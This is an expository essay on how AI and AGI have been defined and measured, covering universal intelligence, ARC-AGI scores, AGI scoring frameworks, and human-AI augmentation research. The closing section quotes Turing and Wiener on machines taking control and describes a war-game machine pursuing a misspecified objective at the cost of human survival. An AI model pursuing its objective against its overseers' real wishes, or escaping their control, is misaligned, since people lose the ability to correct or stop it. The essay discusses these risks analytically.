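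A task may require intelligence from a person but very little from a machine. Legg and Hutter give the example of memory and arithmetic, which appear in some intelligence tests and were once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence, but are trivial for any computer. People tend to stop saying that a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it easily. In a 1994 newsgroup post that Rapaport preserves, a programmer recalled that even windows, menus and the mouse had once counted as AI.

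AI researchers often complain that people stop treating a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it, but this is sometimes reasonable. A person who plays chess at grandmaster level can usually learn to do many other difficult things, so chess is fair evidence of a person's general ability. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory gave people good reason to stop treating chess as evidence of general ability in a machine. The complaint is stronger against critics who name a task as the true test of intelligence and change their minds only after a machine has done it.

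### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to a person, a dog, a robot or a program without using any of them as the standard. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

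Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. It can be any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
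- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
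- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because there are infinitely many environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A more complicated polynomial produces the same four numbers followed by 58, but that answer would be marked wrong.

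To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons and gets a reward for pressing the left one. In the second, it gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The rewards in both are 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so they never add up to more than 1. The third is a game of chess against a strong opponent, with a reward of 1 for winning. If the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 5 and 12 bits long (real ones would be much longer), the environments' weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096.

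The first of three agents presses buttons at random. The second, a simple learner, guesses in the first round that offers a reward and has learned the rule from then on. Its expected total reward is 0.75, made up of half the first reward and all the later ones. The third, a chess program, always wins at chess and presses only the right-hand button in anything else.

| | Left button pays (weight 1/8) | Switching pays (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight 1/4,096) | Υ |
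|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random presser** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0781 |
| **Simple learner** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1172 |
| **Chess program** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The learner scores 480 times as much as the chess program, and even the random presser scores 320 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise give Deep Blue a very low score, because it excelled in one complicated environment but could not exploit the simplest pattern in any other. They allow that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

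AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can calculate the exact value of Υ, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of these run for a very long time and some run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Finding a short program sets an upper limit on K, but in general one can't prove that no shorter program would do. Υ is also a sum of infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing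 K with a measure that takes running time into account. Four years later, Legg and Veness still described building a practical test as "not straightforward" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Statisticians can define a perfectly random sequence, but they can test a real one only for the patterns they think to look for. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, they would have to accept a sequence rigged to pass them. The analogy is good, but it defends only the form of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the razor determines all the weights, and the environments people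 care about may not have short programs.

Like the formula for expected utility, this one doesn't measure whether the rewarded ends are good. Legg and Hutter deliberately left open what causes a reward, so that the definition could cover any goal. In the example, the left button might release a patient's medicine or cut off her oxygen, and the learner's score would be 0.1172 either way. A game that rewards pressing the harmful button has about as short a description as one that rewards pressing the helpful button, so skill at either game raises the score.

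### Working with limited resources and learning quickly

AIXI scores highest partly because the formula leaves out how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter thought it was right to leave this out. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. They would also count an agent that looked up its answers in a gigantic table as intelligent, as long as it performed well in a wide range of environments.

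The AI researcher Pei Wang takes the opposite view. He defines intelligence, in a passage Rapaport quotes, as the capacity to adapt to one's environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". For Wang, this shortage makes intelligence necessary. A system with every answer in a table, or with unlimited time to compute, would not need intelligence, so neither Block's machine nor AIXI would qualify. Wang's definition better fits a system that has to act before it has finished thinking, meets situations its designers did not foresee, and changes its behaviour as a result.

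Wang's definition is closer to the situation of any real machine and, like Russell's bounded optimality, accounts for limits. But it gives no unit of measurement. If one adaptive system learns a little from everything and another learns a lot from a few things, the definition can't be used to decide which is more intelligent. It also concerns how a system works more than what it achieves, so a system that adapts constantly could meet the definition and still be useless to anybody.

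In 2019 François Chollet, the software engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, a definition that can produce a score. If two students get the same mark in an exam, but one studied for a week and the other for a year, the mark measures their skill, and the difference in study time is evidence about their intelligence. Chollet thought AI researchers had been measuring skill rather than intelligence. A developer can raise a program's skill at almost any fixed task by giving it more practice or building in more knowledge, without making it better at learning the next task.

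By this definition, the most intelligent machine is the one that learns the widest range of unfamiliar tasks from the least practice. The definition is hard to apply to commercial AI systems because their developers rarely disclose all the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a task is new to a system. People also don't always want a machine that learns efficiently. A hospital choosing a system to read X-rays will care how often it misses a tumour, and may not care that it needed ten million images to learn.

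### Attempts to score AGI

All these definitions allow for degrees of intelligence or leave the matter open, whereas AGI is supposed to be something a company either has or has not built. In the 2023 Google DeepMind paper that surveyed definitions of AGI, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues tried to replace this threshold with a series of levels. They treated performance and generality as separate dimensions, so a chess program could be far better than any person without being general, and a chatbot could be general without being very good. They did not supply tests for placing a given system on the scale.

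*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. More than thirty people proposed this definition in October 2025, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory in some form.

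Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains and give each a weight of 10 per cent. Within a domain they set smaller tasks, often with a pass mark. One of the five parts of general knowledge, for example, is common sense, worth 2 per cent. To earn this, a system has to score over 85 per cent on a benchmark of everyday physics and over 80 per cent on one of commonsense morality. They gave two OpenAI models the following scores:

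| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

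The table describes AI in 2025, and GPT-5 has since had several successors. The most striking score is the zero that both models received for storing new long-term memories. They had learned a great deal in training, but they could not keep learning from experience as a new employee does.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever it scores on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system with a total of 90 per cent but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

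Another solution is to calculate the total differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models using a range of averages that differ in an exponent, *p*. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average, in which a strength in one domain fully makes up for a weakness in another. Lower values of *p* penalise uneven profiles. When *p* is ½, which means averaging the square roots of the domain scores and squaring the result, GPT-5's total falls from 57 to 49 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 to 15. If one instead multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, both models get zero. No experiment can establish which average is correct, because the choice depends on how far one thinks being good at mathematics compensates for having no memory.

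In 2007, Legg and Hutter described a further drawback of testing machines with material designed for people. A machine could be a collection of separate algorithms written to answer intelligence-test questions, which psychologists can assume a person is not. It could then get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else. Testing across ten domains makes such a machine harder to build, but not impossible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing the domains in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones a favoured system fails, but notes that it doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

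In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own successor to the levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten abilities, but they are rather different. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

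Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system would get a percentile for each of ten abilities. A system that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every ability, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

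### The ARC-AGI tests

The best-known attempt to measure learning directly is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run it, describes the series as measuring general intelligence "through skill acquisition efficiency". In the first two versions, the machine is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so that a system can't succeed just by having trained on a lot of text.

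For several years the results supported Chollet's view that larger language models were gaining skill but not intelligence. Chollet noted, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump. High scores on the second version of the test took a little longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest reached 24 per cent. By July 2026, under different conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent.

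The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), replaced the grids with small games. An agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

The scoring follows from Chollet's definition. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best player sets the standard. An agent's score for a level is the number of actions that player took divided by the number the agent took, then squared and capped at 1. If the player needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent, so an agent that wins by trying everything scores close to zero.

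Scores stayed below 1 per cent through the spring of 2026 and then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the record of a game when it became too long. Astra did better with the second harness and also cost less to run ($19,000 instead of $26,000).

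OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI ran the test with its own settings. It seems unfair to discard a machine's reasoning in this way, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

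But a harness can also do the work that the test is supposed to measure. When researchers wrote one by hand for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet's rule allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use and excludes anything that contains knowledge of the test. Both of Astra's scores are legitimate under that rule. The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for all of them. The 99.9 per cent score better reflects what Astra can do when it keeps its memory. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

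The recent scores may reflect quick learning or extensive relevant practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of similar puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove that it occurred. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger reasoning.

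ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrow range of skills in games with fixed rules and definite goals, and most of what people learn to do is messier than that. Knoop, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work.

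ARC Prize had made the same point at the launch, so this is not another case of withdrawing the word once a machine succeeds. Before Astra's release, Lukas Donkers, one of the games' designers, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a machine could master ARC-AGI-3 without being AGI, but that as long as none had, people could be confident that AGI had not arrived.

This position is consistent, but it means that no score in the series will be enough to show that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize says that the tests measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI and that it will replace them as AI improves. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of machines that improve themselves. Because the series is made up of whatever machines cannot yet do, it will always have something left to measure.

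### Whether a definition can be free of values

Legg and Hutter say that their formula "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is in no way centred on human beings. They based it on computation because every general model of computation that mathematicians have proposed has turned out to be equivalent, which suggests that the concept does not belong to any one culture. The formula also leaves the rewards open, so it measures how well an agent earns them without favouring anyone's view of what is worth achieving.

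This separation of intelligence from good goals is useful to people who worry about AI. If the definition required good goals, a machine that skilfully pursued a terrible one would not count as intelligent, and there would be no convenient word for what made it dangerous. For a related reason, Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do and treat what it tends to do, including how well it is aligned with human values, as a separate subject that also needs testing before anyone deploys the system.

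Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think that such definitions, including universal intelligence, only look neutral. In their view, intelligence is like health or well-being because defining it requires assuming that some abilities are more desirable than others. Researchers disagree about AGI partly because they want different things for society, and a technical definition can hide that disagreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that developers can choose whichever definition suits a benchmark or a sales pitch and still benefit from the favourable associations of the word "intelligence".

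The definitions are good evidence for their claim. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing the same weight as reasoning, and leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Legg and Hutter accept that cultures value different mental abilities, which makes it difficult and "perhaps impossible" to compare people's scores in a truly objective way.

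Legg and Hutter's own formula partly shares this problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so K depends on the choice of reference computer. Suppose the reference computer in the earlier example had the rules of chess built in, so that chess took 3 bits and the two button games took 5 and 7. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the learner 0.029, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference computer is simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove this dependence.

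A defender can accept all this and still say that measurement is objective once someone has chosen the measure. People call knives sharp because they care about cutting, but whether a particular knife is sharp is a matter of fact. That seems right, so a score can be accurate without being a neutral guide to what researchers should build. The argument by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is strongest when a whole field adopts a measure as its target, because the choices behind the measure then help determine which machines people try to make.

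A system that does well on a test of values may still not pursue good ends. In the commonsense part of their test, Hendrycks and colleagues give the sample question of whether people would typically get angry if they learned that someone had burned children for fun. A system can answer correctly by predicting how people would react, whatever it would do itself.

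## The view that AI should extend human abilities

These tests measure what a machine can do without a person's help, whichever definition of intelligence they use. Since about 1960, other computer scientists have instead wanted computers to make people more capable. They think that reproducing or replacing human abilities is the wrong goal, even if researchers can achieve it.

### Licklider and Engelbart

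In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, though he had studied only himself and hoped he wasn't typical. Once, when comparing six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, he spent several hours converting the figures because no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He then learned what he needed from them in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible.

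Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed giving clerical work to computers. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle situations too rare for anyone to have programmed for. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and plot the graphs. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners that depend on each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

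Computer users at the time had to think a problem through in advance, hand over a program and wait for a printout. Licklider pointed out that a battle directed this way would be over before the second step of its planning began. He wanted people to work with a computer while it ran, so it could help them formulate a problem as well as solve it.

Licklider did not think every combination of people and machines was a partnership. Engineers had tried and failed to make some large control systems fully automatic, so the human operators mainly did the jobs the machines could not. He thought these operators were there more to help the machines than to get help from them.

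Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed a similar idea in much more detail. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He thought that people already extend their natural abilities with physical tools, language, training and working methods. A better computer would be only one improvement to this system, and people would need new methods and training to make good use of it.

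Engelbart illustrated this with an architect who designs a building on a screen. The architect chooses the layout and enters the wall thickness, and the computer redraws the building from any angle. It also works out that one window will reflect the sun into drivers' eyes between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. The architect can store the whole design for a builder or client to explore and annotate.

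Douglas Engelbart recommended starting with a team of programmers who would build tools to make themselves better at programming, and then use those tools to build better ones. If they had not become obviously more effective after a year or so, they should adopt a more scientific approach. His laboratory later invented the computer mouse, and in 1968 it gave a famous public demonstration of the mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents.

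The AI laboratories of the time had a different standard of success. Newell and Simon wanted the General Problem Solver to solve problems by itself, and McCarthy later complained when researchers counted a program as a success although a person had done the hardest part, which is the part Licklider's division of labour gives to the person. Engelbart saw no need to wait until scientists understood the mind or made computers more intelligent, because people could build useful systems with the machines they already had. The two groups still needed some of the same equipment, such as the time-sharing systems that Licklider's plan depended on and McCarthy was also pressing for.

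### Human-centred AI

The best-known recent advocate of this view is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In *What alchemy and astrology can teach artificial intelligence researchers* (2019), he compared the dream of independent, human-like machines to the alchemists' dream of turning lead into gold. He thought the dream of human-like machines had distracted researchers from the real progress, which was in systems that enhance people's abilities.

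Engineers have often thought of automation as a single scale. A widely cited version from 1978 has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate and argues that designers should usually aim for a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated but allows a surgeon to make more precise incisions.

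He makes exceptions for airbags, which have to work without human control because nobody could react in time, and for activities such as learning the piano, where the person wants to do the playing. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it.

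Unlike Licklider, Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates or partners. He thinks designers who give up this comparison will make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors, and will be clearer about who is responsible for the results. He is mainly concerned with who controls the machine, whereas Russell is concerned with the objectives people give it.

It can be hard to judge how much control a design gives its user. Shneiderman cites spell-checking as help that preserves the user's control. However, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that treats his work as the fullest modern statement of Engelbart's vision, rates a word processor that has a spell-checker as low in both automation and control.

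### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) makes an influential economic argument for extending human abilities. He accepts that machines that imitate people could create enormous wealth, but worries about who would receive it.

His argument starts from the difference between machines that substitute for workers and machines that complement them. A substitute does what workers already do, while a complement lets them do something they could not do before. Suppose a translator produces work worth $300 a day. If a program doubles her output but is useless without her, an employer could pay her up to $600 a day, less the cost of the program. If another program does her job by itself for $20 a day, no employer has a reason to pay her more than $20 for the same work. Both programs raise productivity, but the second transfers most of the gain from the worker to whoever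 owns the program or buys its output.

Workers have bargaining power when a business can't run without what they know, and they can use it to demand good pay and a say in decisions. Nobody else can own the knowledge in a person's head, and no one person can know enough to run a whole economy, so this power has been spread among many people. Once knowledge is in a machine, a company can own it, copy it and combine it with other knowledge.

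A government could tax the owners and share out the money. Brynjolfsson replies that people whose work nobody needs would have little power to stop the owners from changing the arrangement later. Economic power also tends to bring political power, so these people might be unable to improve their situation, which is the trap in his title. He compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and did not do so.

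Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating human abilities creates less wealth in the long run than extending them. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but the treatment for disease would still have been bloodletting. Most of the value economies have added since then has come from new goods and services.

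He gives a different reason for each group that nevertheless prefers imitation:

- **Researchers** find it easier to set a task that people can already do, because they know that it is possible and useful. It is harder to think of a worthwhile task that neither people nor machines have ever done.
- **Companies** can replace one task at a time and measure the result, without reorganising the whole business. Wages are usually their largest cost, and many investors like firms that can grow without hiring.
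- **Governments** tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. A firm that makes a billion dollars with no employees also avoids the payroll taxes due from one that makes the same profit with a thousand.

Brynjolfsson wants to remove these incentives without slowing down technology, by taxing wages less harshly relative to capital and supporting training.

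The argument about bargaining power is convincing, but extending people's abilities doesn't always protect their jobs or pay. If the program doubles every translator's output and customers want no more translation than before, employers need half as many translators. The program may also make the job so easy that many more people can do it, which pushes down pay. In Brynjolfsson's own example, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and airlines still hired more pilots because so many more people wanted to fly. He warns that past experience like this doesn't guarantee the same result in the future.

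### How people and AI perform together

Engelbart's test was whether people did better with the computer than without it. Recent experiments often also compare people using AI with the AI working alone, to find out whether the people contribute anything.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 doctors, most of them in France. They randomly assigned 44 to work without AI and 53 to give an answer, read suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and then revise their answer if they wished. The top three diagnoses included the correct one in 37.2 per cent of cases for doctors without AI, 57.5 per cent for doctors with AI and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

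The assisted doctors did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they often rejected good advice. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85. Doctors very rarely gave up a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion.

Two earlier trials had the same order of results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system assess each case separately. The system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The clinicians did better than with traditional resources, and the difference between their scores and the AI's own could have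 been due to chance.

| Trial | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, general medicine** | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| **Customised GPT, general diagnosis** | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| **GPT-5, kidney disease** | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The rows aren't comparable because the trials used different cases and scoring. Written cases also make the task easier for the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. McCarthy would have called this a bounded informatic situation.

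The pattern also appears outside medicine. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher on this measure than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70 per cent of unassisted people. But people working with AI scored 0.35 lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

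The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents also did almost all of the review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own checks as small. But they had found the same pattern in 2024, in a conventional review of 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI.

The 2024 review also found that the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 over the better partner alone when that was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. In the 2026 review, AI helped people most when it was better than they were. So a stronger AI tends to improve the person's performance more, but the person is more likely to make the AI's performance worse.

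*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes an exception in the 2024 review, where the combination did better when the task was to create content. It also cites an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best, though that experiment did not test AI alone. In the 2026 review, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as Licklider had proposed. Nobody has yet shown that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments differed in other ways.

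People can also trust AI too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they saw wrong mammogram readings that they believed came from an AI. Telling doctors to trust AI more would therefore correct one kind of error but risk another. They need to know when to trust it, which is difficult if the AI is better at the task than they are.

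### The objection that the line moves

The main objection to this view is that a machine that extends people's abilities today may replace them after a few improvements. A program that drafts replies for a clerk to correct helps the clerk until the drafts no longer need correcting. Its developers may have wanted to help clerks, but they would have done much the same research if they had wanted to replace them.

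For example, the year after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he introduced "advanced chess", in which human players consult a computer. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that these teams almost always beat people or machines playing alone. For some years, advocates of partnership often cited them. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

Advocates of extending human abilities have conceded part of this objection. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership first, lasting perhaps 10 years or 500. Shneiderman accepts that computers can take more control of a task as its setting becomes standardised, as happened with lifts. Brynjolfsson admits that it is harder in practice than in theory to tell technologies that complement workers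 from those that replace them, which is partly why he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies.

Brynjolfsson's best reply is that the amount of work is not fixed. As machines take over old tasks, people find new ones, and 60 per cent of workers now have occupations that did not exist in 1940. He also cites a 2018 study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. But machines have improved a lot since 2018, and an employer can cut jobs without automating any of them completely. His reply also depends on people being better than machines at enough of the new tasks. They have been with every earlier technology, but they would not be if researchers built the general-purpose machine that Simon and Newell had in mind.

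Another reply is that people can improve on the results of a more accurate machine if they have information it lacks. Suppose that an AI diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly and a doctor 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 3 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.3), so a team that could always tell which of them was right would score 97 per cent. If the doctor is right only when the AI is also right, the team can't do better than 90 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this overlap in information as central to whether people should work with AI, and warns that people often misjudge it. A doctor who has read the same scan as the AI may treat its agreement as independent confirmation when the same shadow has misled both.

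This reply gives designers something practical to do, such as asking the doctor to report what she saw when she examined the patient instead of to check the AI's conclusion. This approach will work as long as people have information that machines lack. That may not last if hospitals give the machines cameras, sensors and full medical records.

Of the tasks Licklider gave to people, setting goals is the one that more accurate machines are least likely to take over. A machine may be better than a doctor at estimating the chance that an operation will succeed. But whether the operation is worth the risk still depends on what the patient wants, and even perfect estimates of the risks would not include that information.

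## The view that machines should be beneficial by design

Some researchers, especially Stuart Russell, want to change the goal of AI. They think a machine should count as a success only if it finds out what people want and helps them get it, however good it is at achieving objectives. They worry that a machine's objective may leave out things people care about, a worry older than the term "artificial intelligence". For example, a doctor can ask a patient whether an operation is worth the risk. A machine acting for the patient needs the same information, but under the standard model it has only what its designers thought to put in its objective.

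### Turing and Wiener on losing control

Turing raised the worry in two talks in 1951, both quoted in Russell's conference slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. In a radio broadcast, Turing said that if machines could think, they might think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought humans should feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected the danger within a thousand years, if it came at all. In the other talk, to a learned society in Manchester, he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

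Turing was fond of jokes, and historians disagree about how seriously he meant this. He didn't explain why a more intelligent machine would end up in control, or what anyone could do about it beyond switching the machine off.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by a set of weighted factors, and adjusted the weights by studying which ones went with won games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

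Wiener worried as much about machines' speed as about their skill. People might understand in principle everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished. Being able to stop the machine would then be of little use, because they couldn't tell in time that they should. He compared their position to that of a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

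Wiener gave two practical examples. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine that controls nuclear weapons has to train on war games, because training it on real wars would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival.

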